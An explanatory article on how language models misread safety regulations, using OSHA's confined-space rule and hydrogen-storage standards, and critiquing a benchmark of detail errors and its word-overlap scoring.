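# How language models misread safety regulations, and how a misreading becomes a hazard

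## What a safety regulation says and how a language model reads it

Safety regulations are legally binding rules on what people must do to keep known hazards from causing harm. They specify, for example, how much pressure a storage tank may hold, how a shipper must pack a corrosive liquid, and which tests must be done before a worker climbs into a sewer. Large language models are computer programs, trained on a very large body of writing, that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Engineers, shippers, safety officers and regulators now use them to find, summarise and apply safety rules. The models' answers usually read well, but some change a limit, drop a condition or use an exception that does not apply. A person who acts on such an answer can break the rule while believing they are following it.

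### Which texts bind

People often use "the regulations" loosely to mean several kinds of documents with different legal force. In US workplace safety, the highest of these is a statute, the Occupational Safety and Health Act. It requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, and to comply with the standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues. Those standards are the regulations in the strict sense, and they bind employers directly. They are published in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), where Title 29, Part 1910 covers general industry. Some states run their own OSHA-approved plans, and their rules can differ from the federal ones.

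Technical standards come from engineering societies and similar bodies, and have the force of law only when a regulation adopts them. CustomsMobile's *Incorporation by reference*, a copy of 29 CFR 1910.6, states that an adopted standard has the same force as OSHA's own standards, but only in its mandatory provisions and only in the edition that the regulation names. To enforce any other edition, OSHA must first publish a document in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. So an engineer who asks a model about such a standard may get a correct account of an edition that has no legal force.

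Guidance explains a rule without adding to it. OSHA answers employers' questions in interpretation letters, which people evidently need. OSHA's *Letters of Interpretation* lists, under a single paragraph, a 2005 letter on what "potential atmospheric hazard" means. Letters can also become outdated. OSHA (2012) ended one by noting that the agency periodically reviews its enforcement guidance and may correct it, and that later rulemaking can also affect it. When a rail-car company sent in a letter that a regional office had written to someone else, OSHA (1994) went back to the regulation and restated what the paragraph requires.

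The remaining layers, licence conditions and site procedures, are local. A licence condition binds only the holder whose licence contains it. OSHA's nearest equivalent is a variance, which lets a named employer follow other conditions in place of the standard. OSHA's *Federal Register* index lists a permanent variance for Ballard Marine Construction's work on a tunnel project. An employer writes a site procedure for its own people, and the procedure can be stricter than the regulation. Under Virginia Tech's *Reclassifying Confined Spaces*, every confined space at the university counts as permit-required until someone reclassifies it. A model would be wrong to present this procedure as federal law, but if it gives a Virginia Tech employee only the federal rule, it omits a requirement the employee has to follow.

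### The confined-space rule

The US rule on permit-required confined spaces, 29 CFR 1910.146, is a good example because it contains nearly every kind of wording that causes language models trouble. A confined space, such as a tank, silo or vault, is one that a person can fully enter and work in, that has limited ways in or out, and that is not designed for continuous occupancy. It becomes a permit space when it also has a serious hazard, such as dangerous air or loose material that could engulf an entrant. OSHA's *Permit-Required Confined Spaces* (1993), the notice that introduced the rule, explains that the configuration of these spaces makes it harder to protect the people inside. An employer who sends workers into a permit space therefore needs a written programme, and before each entry a supervisor signs a permit that records the hazards, the acceptable conditions and the test results.

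The printed Code is the official legal text, and OSHA (2018) is one annual edition of it. The government also maintains an electronic version, the eCFR, which is more current but is not an official legal edition. eCFR's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, up to date as of 10 July 2026, still lists §1910.146, and a copy of the rule at omb.report has the same oxygen limits as the 2018 print edition. Other parts of Title 29 are still being amended. As of 10 July, the title's latest amendment dated from 6 July, and eCFR's *Occupational Health and Environmental Control*, retrieved a little later, gives 16 July as the latest amendment date.

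The rule's best-known numerical limit is the oxygen range. Air counts as hazardous when its oxygen concentration is "below 19.5 percent or above 23.5 percent". Ordinary air holds about 21 percent, between the two limits, and a summary that mentions only a lack of oxygen omits the upper one. Because the rule says "below", air at exactly 19.5 percent is still within the range. A sample programme for sewer entry, which OSHA prints in an appendix to the same rule, instead describes oxygen deficiency as "equal to or less than 19.5%", but the legal limit is the one in the rule itself.

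That range belongs to a defined term, "hazardous atmosphere", which covers more than the everyday phrase suggests. It includes flammable gas above 10 percent of the minimum concentration that can burn, combustible dust at or above its own minimum, too little or too much oxygen, toxic substances above their exposure limits, and any other air that is immediately dangerous to life or health. The definition contains no figures for the toxic substances, only a cross-reference to two other parts of the Code, subparts G and Z. Subpart Z has nearly forty sections, including separate ones for benzene, lead and formaldehyde. A reader therefore cannot tell from §1910.146 alone whether a given concentration of benzene makes the air hazardous.

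Paragraph (c)(1) applies unconditionally. The employer "shall evaluate the workplace" to find out whether it has permit spaces. Paragraph (c)(2) applies only "If the workplace contains permit spaces", and requires the employer to warn exposed employees with danger signs or something equally effective. Paragraph (c)(5)(i) contains the exception. An employer "need not comply" with most of the permit procedure, "provided that" six conditions hold. An OSHA enforcement directive on the website of the North Carolina Department of Labor summarizes the exception in a sentence that covers only two of them, that the air is the only hazard and that continuous forced ventilation alone keeps the space safe. The summary is fair for an inspector who has the rule to hand, but a supervisor who doesn't could miss the other four conditions.

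Most of the legal force of such a text depends on a few short words, whose meaning depends on the words around them and on whether that part of the text is binding. "Shall" marks a requirement, as does "must", which the rule uses occasionally. "Should" marks a recommendation, and OSHA uses it throughout Appendix B, on how to test the air. "May" can mark permission, as where an employer "may use the alternate procedures". But under the same procedures an employee "may not enter the space" until the fans have cleared any hazardous atmosphere, which is a prohibition. The rule also describes air that "may expose employees" to injury, where "may" means only that something is possible. The sample programmes in Appendix C use "shall" often (pumps and lines "shall be disconnected, blinded and locked out"), but it does not create a requirement there, because OSHA labels all the appendices as non-mandatory.

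People who draft standards also confuse these words. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of standards, has an error category for this problem. The errors listed include "should" where the text needs "shall", "may" for "shall", "should not" for "shall not", and an obligation word that contradicts the rest of its clause. The text a model reads can therefore contain a confused obligation before the model makes any error of its own.

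### How a model processes such a text

The simplest tasks people give models with safety text are looking up facts ("what is the oxygen limit?") and summarizing. Judging whether a described situation meets a rule is harder, as is drafting permits and procedures. Some users also have a model translate requirements into software rules, so that a program can raise an alarm or block a step without anyone rereading the text.

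Whatever the job, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number the model can compute with. A common word is often one token, while a figure such as "19.5" may become several. The tokens of the rule, the question and any instructions then go into the context window, which limits how much text the model can take in at once. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, used models with windows of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, and some commercial models accept far more. The confined-space rule without its appendices fills about ten printed pages and fits easily. A realistic compliance question can need much more than one rule. In the longest tests that Liu and colleagues built, 8 to 15 documents totaled 32,000 to 64,000 tokens.

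When the collection is too large for the window, or too expensive to send in full each time, developers use retrieval. A search program cuts the documents into passages, ranks them by how closely they match the question, and puts the top few into the window. The model sees only those passages. If the search returns the paragraph on oxygen but leaves out a note two paragraphs later, the window may contain no sign that the note exists.

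The model generates its answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. The probabilities depend on the text in the context window and on the patterns the model learned in training. When the rule is in the window, its wording normally influences the answer strongly, but the learned patterns still have an effect. If most of the safety writing in the training data treats a precaution as good practice, "should" can be a likely next word even where the rule uses "shall".

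The calculation favors text that fits, and a false statement of a rule can fit as well as a true one, so good prose is no evidence of a correct reading. Liu and colleagues use the term "detail hallucinations" for errors such as confusing "operators shall hold" a certificate with "operators should hold" a certificate. Both are grammatical, but only "shall" creates a duty. They distinguish these errors from cases where a model fabricates an entire claim. In their scheme, a detail error can change any of five parts of a requirement (limit, unit, scope, obligation level or condition) and leave the rest of the sentence intact.

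An accurate quotation from a regulation can still mislead if it is incomplete. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) describes a model that was asked for an example of a regulatory statement. The model gave one sentence about the loads an aircraft structure must bear, with a section reference and a confident explanation. The expert who reviewed the answer objected that the actual statement was much longer and had to be read with the preceding text and an accompanying figure. A reader without the source could not have known this from the answer.

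In the one relevant measurement, longer answers were less well supported by their source text. *ComplianceNLP* (2026), which covers a system that checks financial regulations, reports grounding accuracy, roughly how well the source text supports what the model wrote. It was 96.1 percent for outputs under 50 tokens, 93.8 percent for those of 50 to 150, and 89.4 percent for longer ones. The result may not carry over to safety rules, and harder questions may simply get longer answers, so the figures do not prove that length causes error. They are still a reason not to assume that a more detailed answer comes from a more careful reading.

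### Misreading, recall error and invention

A wrong answer about a rule can arise in three ways, and the confined-space rule can supply an example of each.

Paragraph (c)(7) lets an employer reclassify a permit space as an ordinary confined space once all its hazards have been eliminated. Suppose a model has this paragraph in its context window when a supervisor asks about a tank with a fan running. The model answers that the ventilation has eliminated the hazard, so the tank no longer needs a permit. This is wrong because, under the note to the paragraph, control by forced air ventilation "does not constitute elimination of the hazards". If the context window included the note, the answer is a misreading, meaning an output that changes what a text requires even though the model had the text.

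Now suppose the supervisor supplies no text and asks who must evaluate the workplace for permit spaces. The model answers that §1910.146 assigns the task to a "competent person". The rule assigns it to the employer and does not use that term. A related rule on confined spaces in construction defines the term, as J. J. Keller's *Understanding Confined Space* points out in comparing the two, and §1910.146 expressly excludes construction. This is a recall error, meaning a wrong statement of a rule made from training alone. The two rules are easy to mix up because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Like the general-industry rule, OSHA's *Confined Spaces in Construction* has sections on a permit programme, entry permits, training and the duties of attendants.

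An invention is a rule, clause or citation that exists in no source. An example is an answer to the supervisor that cites §1910.146(m) as requiring a second gas meter at every entry. The rule ends at paragraph (l), so there is no paragraph (m) to misread or misremember.

The invented paragraph is the easiest of these errors to catch, because anyone who looks for (m) will not find it. The "competent person" answer is a little harder to catch, because the section exists and the reader has to notice that a term is missing from it. The answer about the fan is worse, because it cites a real paragraph that does allow reclassification, so a hurried check of the citation would seem to confirm it.

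The answer alone does not always show which kind of error it contains. The sentence about the fan would look the same if the search program had returned paragraph (c)(7)(i) without the note. The fault would then have begun in retrieval, and more careful reading would not have helped, because the model never had the decisive words. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs a record of which passages were in the window when the model answered.

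## Errors inside a single requirement: limits, units, scope, obligation and conditions

The answer about the fan was wrong about what counts as eliminating a hazard. Many misreadings are smaller and change only one detail of a requirement. Liu and colleagues distinguish five such details and write a requirement as (b, u, σ, ℓ, φ), where b is the limit, u the unit, σ the scope, ℓ the obligation level and φ the condition. Any value that differs from the one in the text is an error, so one sentence can contain several errors.

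Most of their examples concern hydrogen storage. Hydrogen is so light that operators have to compress it heavily to store a useful amount. Engineers often state the pressure in megapascals (MPa), each about ten times atmospheric pressure.

| Part | The text | The model's version | Effect in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | at most 70 MPa | at most 75 MPa | Looser |
| Unit | 70 MPa | 70 bar | Stricter, by a factor of ten |
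| Scope | stationary storage | all storage systems | Stricter for mobile storage |
| Obligation level | operators shall hold a certificate | operators should hold a certificate | Looser |
| Condition | applies when pressure is above 50 MPa | applies at any pressure | Stricter below 50 MPa |

An error that makes a rule too strict mostly wastes money, while one that makes it too loose can get someone hurt, so the direction of an error matters at least as much as the number of errors. The directions in the table apply only to these examples, because the same type of error can go the other way in a different rule.

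### Limits and units

Raising a maximum loosens a requirement, but raising a minimum tightens it. The oxygen range in the confined-space rule has both a minimum and a maximum. If a model added one percentage point to each, the employer would reject some acceptable air as too low in oxygen, which is a nuisance, but would also accept some air with too much oxygen, in which materials burn more readily.

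The size of a numerical error does not reliably show how dangerous it is. *Storage and transportation systems for gaseous hydrogen* (Standardization Administration of PRC, 2017), a Chinese national standard, has two similar limits close together. Operators must flush a system until it contains no more than 0.5 percent oxygen before starting it up, and no more than 0.4 percent hydrogen before hot work such as welding. A model that swapped the figures would raise the hydrogen limit by a quarter, but 0.5 percent is still far below the roughly 4 percent at which hydrogen can burn in air. Going from 70 to 75 MPa is a rise of only 7 percent, and whether it is dangerous depends on how much spare strength the vessel has.

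Unit errors are usually larger. One version of *Gaseous hydrogen cylinders and tubes for stationary storage*, from the British standards body BSI, covers vessels up to 110 MPa. Another version gives the same pressure as 1,100 bar. A model that combines the number from one version with the unit from the other is wrong by a factor of ten, because one megapascal is ten bar. If the result is 110 bar, the plant can hardly operate and somebody will probably ask why. If it is 1,100 MPa, the limit never restricts operation, so nobody has a reason to question it.

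Some units have no fixed conversion between them. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a daily capacity of 500 kilograms of hydrogen became 500 cubic metres. That volume weighs about 45 kilograms at atmospheric pressure and about 20 tonnes at 70 MPa, so the wrong unit can make the capacity look much smaller or much larger than it is.

### Scope

Extending a restriction to more equipment makes the rules stricter, while extending a permission makes them looser. Misreading the scope can also substitute one rule for another. BSI's *Gaseous hydrogen land vehicle fuel containers* covers vehicle tanks with a nominal working pressure of up to 70 MPa. If a model treats the stationary-storage standard as covering all hydrogen storage, an engineer working on a truck's fuel tank may see that standard's 110 MPa instead of the 70 MPa in the correct document. The 110 MPa figure is also a maximum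 allowable pressure, while the 70 MPa figure is a nominal one, and an answer that quotes only the numbers omits this difference.

Each figure marks the range of vessels that the standard covers, not an operating limit. Similarly, the Chinese standard applies to systems with a working pressure of up to 140 MPa, but this does not permit anyone to run a particular tank at that pressure. A model that presents 140 MPa as the permitted maximum has copied the number and unit correctly but mistaken the standard's scope for an operating limit.

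### Obligation level

OSHA's early history shows how much a rule's legal force depends on whether it says "shall" or "should". When the agency began, it adopted many private standards as law, including provisions that only said what an employer "should" do. *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) recounts that OSHA long maintained that these provisions bound employers too. When employers challenged this, the commission that reviews OSHA's citations sided with them, as did most of the appeal courts that heard such cases. OSHA then revoked 153 provisions, nearly all of them advisory.

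The advisory "should" provisions could leave workers with less legal protection than no provision at all. Where no specific standard applies, OSHA can normally enforce the statute's general duty on recognised hazards. But the commission had ruled that OSHA could not use the general duty against a hazard while a "should" provision covered it.

The opposite change also failed when OSHA turned a "should" about guardrails on platforms more than ten feet high into "shall", and a federal appeals court held the resulting standard invalid. A model that changes "should" to "shall" describes a duty that nobody can enforce. This error is usually safer than the reverse, but an inspector who relies on it could issue an invalid citation.

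A model would also be wrong to leave out everything marked "should". OSHA kept 41 of the provisions it had proposed to revoke, some because a mandatory rule depended on them. For example, one rule required safety belts, and the next provision advised self-closing fasteners. Without that advice, an employer would know less about what makes a belt adequate.

A document can contain both requirements and recommendations on the same subject. Under the Chinese hydrogen standard, rooms with an explosion hazard "shall" have hydrogen detectors linked to an exhaust fan, while detectors "should" go wherever hydrogen is likely to leak and collect. A summary that uses "should" for all detectors turns the requirement for rooms with an explosion hazard into a recommendation.

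*The Deontic Gap* (2026) compares AI-generated text with text by contemporary human writers and finds that the AI text uses fewer positive obligation words in every comparison. This gives some reason to expect that a model may weaken or omit "shall" when it paraphrases a rule. However, the finding concerns the models' own writing and does not establish that they weaken a rule they have in front of them.

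*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) looks at reading instead. Models including GPT-4o tended to treat a sentence as an obligation whenever it contained a modal word, whether or not the context justified it. When the researchers substituted weaker expressions, the models identified far fewer obligations, even in sentences about real duties. People might also read softer wording as less binding, so part of that drop may be reasonable. But regulations often impose duties without a modal verb, as when the Chinese standard makes it "strictly forbidden" to bring fire sources into explosion-hazard areas. A model that relies on "shall" and "must" could underrate such duties.

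*Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* describes a design for checking obligation words that has a related limitation. Ordinary software first picks out sentences that contain modal expressions, and a model then checks them for seven types of error. In the sample prompt, the model gets one sentence with its section number and title. This is enough to spot a badly worded sentence, but not to notice that another clause on the same subject has a different obligation level.

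### Conditions

When a model drops the words "when pressure > 50 MPa", every operator appears to need a certificate. The error makes no difference to a plant at 75 MPa, which needs certified operators anyway, but a plant at 30 MPa would pay for certificates that the rule does not require.

The effect reverses when the condition limits a permission. Without its six conditions, the exception in the confined-space rule becomes a general permission to skip most of the permit procedure. Anyone checking for missing conditions therefore needs to know whether the sentence imposes a requirement or grants a permission. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors in scope, obligation and conditions are often more consequential than wrong numbers. This is plausible, but their scoring does not measure consequences.

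### What the five parts leave out

The scheme does not represent the direction of a comparison separately. "At most 70 MPa" and "at least 70 MPa" have the same number and unit, and the scoring rule for limits compares only numbers. Applied literally, the rule would pass a model that turned a maximum into a minimum.

The error categories also have no place for the action that a rule demands. In an example from Liu and colleagues, "operators shall hold certification" became "operators should receive training", which they classify as an error of obligation level. But training is also different from certification. If the model had written "operators shall receive training", the obligation level would be correct but the requirement would still be wrong.

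### How often models get the details wrong

To measure these errors, Liu and colleagues built a test called DetailBench from 172 real regulatory documents and 150 synthetic ones generated from templates. The real documents are 65 Chinese national standards on hydrogen, 31 parts of the US Code of Federal Regulations on transport and the environment, and 76 European Union regulations. For each question, a model receives 1 to 15 documents and must judge whether a described situation complies. It must also list the relevant requirements with their details and quote its evidence.

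Three experts with compliance experience prepared the correct answers. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.81 for the compliance verdict and 0.76 for the details. That is good agreement by the usual conventions, but the specialists still sometimes disagreed about the details. The paper reports the same two figures for a separate exercise in which three experts rated 200 model outputs. That would be quite a coincidence, so the figures need some caution. For the synthetic documents, a program generated the answers and people checked only a sample.

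The main score is the detail error rate, the number of wrong details divided by the number of details checked. In symbols, if there are K details, d* is the correct value of a detail and d̂ is the model's value, then

detail error rate = (1/K) × Σ 1[d̂ ≠ d*]

where the bracketed term is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. If a model gets 3 of 10 details wrong, its rate is 0.3. Every detail has the same weight, whether it is the maximum pressure of a tank or its daily output. The sum also covers only the details in the correct answer, so a requirement that the model invents does not raise its score.

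These results are for models without special training for the task. The figure before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Detail error rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.14 |

Within the Qwen family, the rate halved from the smallest model to the largest, but the best model in the table still got about one detail in seven wrong. Compliance verdicts, which had only two possible answers, were also unreliable. GPT-4o got 78 percent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 65 percent.

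For Qwen2.5-7B, errors in units had the highest rate (0.34), followed by limits (0.30), obligation levels (0.27), conditions (0.26) and scope (0.24). Part of the difference may come from the marking, which requires an exact match for a number or a unit but only enough of the right words for a scope or a condition. These rates therefore don't establish that units are harder for models than scope.

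The same model did worse with longer inputs. Its detail error rate was 0.22 for inputs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, 0.29 for 16,000 to 32,000 and 0.36 for 32,000 to 64,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on details declines faster than overall performance. But the difference is tiny in percentage points, as the detail error rate rose by 14 points from the shortest inputs to the longest and the share of wrong verdicts rose by 13.

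The last figure, 0.36, may also include errors that are not misreadings. The paper lists Qwen2.5-7B with a context window of 32,000 tokens, and the longest inputs start at about that length. Unless the researchers extended the window, the software must have cut off some of the text, and part of the 0.36 would come from passages the model never received. The rise from 0.22 to 0.29 does not have this problem, and it is based on many more samples (1,215 short and 519 medium, compared with 266 long).

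### The hydrogen store at 75 MPa

One case from the benchmark shows how a wrong limit can produce a wrong decision. A hydrogen storage facility operates at 75 MPa. It has leak detection and an emergency shutdown system, and its operators have basic safety training but no certificate for high-pressure work. In the documents the model received, storage pressure "shall not exceed 70.0 MPa", and facilities above 50 MPa need certified operators. The facility therefore breaks both rules, and its pressure is about 7 percent over the limit.

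Qwen2.5-7B, without special training, answered that the pressure must not exceed 75 MPa, a figure it had copied from the question instead of using the one in the standard. It also cited the wrong passage and left out the certification requirement. A manager who checked the plant against this answer would conclude that it was running exactly at its limit, and would not learn that the operators lacked a certificate.

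Copying the plant's own operating pressure into the rule as the limit is worse than a random error, because the plant then always passes. A random error could make the limit too high or too low, and a limit that is too low at least prompts someone to check it. If the plant operated at 80 MPa, the same mistake would give a limit of 80 MPa. Liu and colleagues present the case as representative but do not report how often models copied a figure in this way. Anyone can routinely test for this error by repeating a question with a different operating pressure and checking whether the stated limit changes.

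The relevant rules also made up only about 2,000 of the input's roughly 25,000 tokens, most of which were padding.

The 70 MPa limit is not reliable evidence of Chinese law. Liu and colleagues attribute it to GB/T 34542, but they could not get the full text of some Chinese standards and reconstructed them from public metadata and clause structures. Part 1 of the actual GB/T 34542, the hydrogen standard with the two flushing limits, applies to systems at up to 140 MPa. Code of China's *Essential requirements for the safety of hydrogen systems* lists Parts 2 and 3 as methods for testing metals. A separate Chinese standard for stationary storage at fuelling stations, *Safety technical requirements for hydrogen storage devices used in hydrogen fuelling station* (2017), covers design pressures of up to 100 MPa. A general ceiling of 70 MPa would be odd alongside these documents and may have come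 from the reconstruction.

The model still misread the text, because the document contained 70 and the model answered 75. The doubt about the source instead affects how well results on these documents predict results on real regulations.

### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The same doubt applies to other documents in DetailBench. In one passage, the paper describes all 65 Chinese standards as reconstructed, but in another it says only a subset were. If all were, the researchers partly wrote more than a third of the "real" documents. The worked example labels GB/T 24499 as an environmental standard, while H2tools' *Technology glossary for gaseous hydrogen, hydrogen energy and hydrogen energy system* lists the standard's 2009 edition as a set of definitions.

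The paper also has a puzzling American example, a rule that "applies to stationary storage only", which it attributes to Part 178 of Title 49. The official contents page for that part is eCFR's *Specifications for Packagings*, and according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, the part covers packaging and containers for transporting hazardous materials. A rule that applies only to stationary storage does not belong there. The attribution may simply be wrong, but it means a reader cannot trace the paper's main illustration of a scope error to the regulation.

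The scoring of scopes, obligation levels and conditions has a more serious weakness. The software ignores case and punctuation and measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct text. The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the answer's words that appear in the correct text, and recall (R) is the share of the correct text's words that appear in the answer. A score of 0.8 or more counts as a match, and people check scores between 0.7 and 0.9 by hand.

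Suppose a rule requires a supervisor to be present "if the operator does not hold a valid certificate for pressure work". That condition has twelve words. If a model drops "not", the supervisor has to be present for certified operators but not for uncertified ones. All eleven of the model's words appear in the original, so precision is 1. Recall is 11/12, or about 0.92, and F1 is 22/23, or about 0.96. The software accepts the reversed condition as correct, and nobody checks it because the score is above 0.9.

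This can happen with conditions of ordinary length. A six-word condition that loses one word still scores 0.91. Replacing one word, such as "above" with "below", escapes the manual check if the condition has eleven or more words. Errors in symbols may also go unnoticed. The standard list of punctuation marks in the Python programming language includes < and >. If the researchers used that list to remove punctuation, "pressure > 50 MPa" and "pressure < 50 MPa" would be identical when the software compared them.

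The scoring is probably less likely to miss mistakes in obligation level. The annotators marked the obligation keyword, which is short, so "should" instead of "shall" scores 0 and "shall" instead of "shall not" scores about 0.67, and both count as errors.

Scoring by word overlap can also mark correct answers as wrong. The paper presents "for facilities > 50.0 MPa" as a correct version of "when pressure > 50 MPa". Even if the software treats 50 and 50.0 as equal, the two phrases share little more than the number and the unit, and their F1 is well below 0.7. A correct conversion from 70 MPa to 700 bar could also fail, since the number and the unit must each match exactly. The published rates may therefore be too low for some kinds of error and too high for others. They are still good evidence that such errors are common in these models, though only weak evidence about which kind is most common.

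All the models also date from 2024, and their developers have since released several newer generations. The researchers gave them plain instructions without worked examples, and acknowledge that better prompting might have helped the commercial models. Current models probably make fewer of these errors, but there seem to be no published DetailBench results for them.

The closest newer evidence comes from informal technical specifications. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), a system built on a language model extracted requirements from such documents and missed 28 of the 71 on a list that people had prepared. It captured the main functions well but often left out strict logical limits and prerequisites, such as the conditions that stop a process from repeating forever. These omissions resemble the dropped conditions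 and the missing certification rule in DetailBench. Regulations are formal documents, so the share of missed requirements may not carry over to them.

### From one detail to a hundred

The lowest detail error rate that Liu and colleagues report is 0.06, for the 72B model after training with their own method. But a user needs every detail of a requirement to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that all five details of a requirement are right is 0.94⁵, or about 73 percent. For a hundred details, roughly twenty requirements, it is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. At GPT-4o's error rate of 0.16, the chance for five details is about 42 percent.

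Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a model overlooks a requirement, as it did with the operators' certificate, it misses all of that requirement's details at once. This clustering leaves more requirements fully correct but makes the remaining failures worse. At the extreme, if the five details of each requirement were always all right or all wrong, 94 percent of requirements would be right, and the chance of getting twenty in a row right would rise from 0.2 percent to about 29 percent.

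Errors could also be spread out so that no requirement contains more than one. Then 30 percent of requirements would have an error and 70 percent would be right. So if each detail has a 6 percent chance of being wrong, between 70 and 94 percent of requirements must be fully correct, however the errors are related. The range is much wider for a hundred details, so the 0.2 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent.

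The rate will also vary between documents. On the 7B model, the same trained method had an error rate of 0.08 on short inputs and 0.15 on long ones, so an average can be too optimistic for the long questions that compliance work often involves. Liu and colleagues suggest that a rate of 0.06 would let auditors concentrate on flagged cases instead of rechecking every detail, although they also call human verification essential. But an auditor who knows only that about six details in a hundred are wrong still needs a way to identify them.

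## Exceptions, combined conditions, cross-references and defined terms

Regulations often put a duty, its exceptions and the definitions of its terms in separate clauses, which the reader has to combine. A model can reproduce each clause accurately but combine them wrongly, so an auditor could check every limit, unit and obligation word in an answer and still miss the error.

### The confined-space exception, step by step

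Paragraph (c)(5)(i) of the confined-space rule frees an employer from most of the permit procedure on six conditions, which OSHA's *§ 1910.146* (2018) letters from A to F. In shortened form they are:

- A: The employer can demonstrate that dangerous air, actual or potential, is the only hazard.
- B: The employer can demonstrate that continuous forced-air ventilation alone keeps the space safe to enter.
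- C: The employer has monitoring and inspection data that support A and B.
- D: If someone had to enter the space to collect those data, that entry followed the full permit procedure.
- E: The employer has documented the findings and data and makes them available to the workers who enter or to their representatives.
- F: Entry follows a shorter set of alternate procedures, which include testing the air beforehand and running the fans until everyone has left.

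The word "and" before F joins the whole list, so the permit duties fall away only if all six conditions hold. With ∧ for "and", that is

permit duties fall away ⇔ A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ D ∧ E ∧ F

One failed condition is enough to keep the duties in force. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or",

permit duties apply ⇔ ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬C ∨ ¬D ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬F

A model that reads "all" as "any" joins the six conditions for the exception with ∨ instead of ∧. The table compares the two readings for four spaces. Nobody had to enter any of these spaces to collect data, so D, which restricts only such entries, is automatically true.

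| Space | A | B | C | D | E | F | Permit duties if "all" | Permit duties if "any" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault with bad air, fans sufficient, records complete | true | true | true | true | true | true | fall away | fall away |
| The same vault without the records | true | true | true | true | false | true | apply | fall away |
| Tank where fumes build up faster than the fans clear them | true | false | false | true | false | false | apply | fall away |
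| Silo with good air and grain that can bury a worker | false | false | false | true | false | false | apply | fall away |

Under the "any" reading, the silo qualifies only because of D. D alone would exempt every permit space that nobody had to enter to collect data, whatever its hazard and even if it had no fan. A reading that includes only A and B, like the summary in the enforcement directive, gives the right answer for the tank and the silo but wrongly exempts the vault without records.

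An exempt employer does not have to post an attendant outside, isolate the space from pipes and machinery, have a supervisor sign a permit, arrange for rescue, or attach entrants to a retrieval line. In the vault with complete records, the fans and air tests make up for much of this. But they do not help a worker who is sinking into grain without an attendant to raise the alarm or a line for anyone to pull.

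The numbering is also easy to misread. The exception lifts paragraphs (d) to (f) and (h) to (k), but not (g), so the training duty in (g) always remains. Condition D refers to all of (d) to (k). If a model used that range for the exception, it would remove the training duty too.

### "And" and "or"

The same rule contains lists in which every condition must be met and lists in which one is enough. A confined space must have all three features in its definition, but it becomes a permit space if it has "one or more" of four dangerous characteristics. A model that read the second list as requiring all four would classify hardly any tank or silo as a permit space.

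Some sentences mix the two words. The retrieval line normally attaches to a chest or full-body harness. An employer may use wristlets instead after demonstrating that a harness "is infeasible or creates a greater hazard and that" wristlets are the safest and most effective alternative. If I stands for infeasible, H for a greater hazard and S for safest and most effective, the correct reading is

wristlets allowed ⇔ (I ∨ H) ∧ S

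The typical wrong reading is I ∨ (H ∧ S), which allows wristlets whenever a harness is infeasible, even if something else would be safer. The second "that" in the sentence marks the correct grouping, and a paraphrase can easily lose it. *LEXam* (2025), a test built from 340 law exams, lists inaccurate paraphrase of statutes as a common error that led models to misinterpret the law.

No published test seems to use the confined-space exception, but models confused "all" and "any" in a test on Japanese statutes. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a system that combines the judgments of nine language-model "experts" on yes-or-no questions. It answered 79 of 82 correctly, the joint best result among 33 entries. In one of the three failures, all nine experts missed the difference between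 the Japanese words for "all" and "any". One error in 82 is a low rate, but combining the experts' judgments cannot correct an error they all make.

### "Unless", "except" and "only if"

"Unless" introduces the case in which a duty does not apply. Under the confined-space rule, employers must use retrieval systems unless the equipment "would increase the overall risk of entry or would not contribute to the rescue". With R for more risk and C for a contribution to the rescue, this means

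retrieval system required ⇔ ¬(R ∨ ¬C) ⇔ ¬R ∧ C

The equipment is mandatory when it would help and would not add to the overall risk. If a model reverses the exception, its answer requires the equipment where it is dangerous or useless and omits it where it could save someone. *RuleWeaver* (2026), which tests 11 models on scenarios governed by many rules, reports such a reversal. Unpaid fees accrued interest unless an exception applied, and the only relevant fact was an email promising a future draft, which was not enough. The model found the email but reversed the condition and reached the opposite legal result.

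Another error is to treat an exception as cancelling the main rule. In the other two failures on the Japanese test, most of the nine experts read a clause beginning with "provided that" as negating the rule it qualified.

An exception can change a duty rather than remove it. Employers must test the air in a permit space before entry, "except that" if they cannot isolate the space, as in a sewer, they must test as far as feasible beforehand and monitor the air continuously wherever people are working. A model that reads the exception as "sewers need no testing" removes a precaution in a place where the air can change at any time.

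"Only if" states a necessary condition, which may not be sufficient. Workers may enter under the permit procedure only if a supervisor has signed the permit:

entry allowed → permit signed

When a rule allows entry only if a permit is signed, the typical mistake is to conclude that a signed permit is enough. But the supervisor has to cancel the permit when a condition it does not allow arises in or near the space, so a permit signed in the morning may no longer be valid in the afternoon. Recent measurements of how models handle "only if" in regulations are hard to find.

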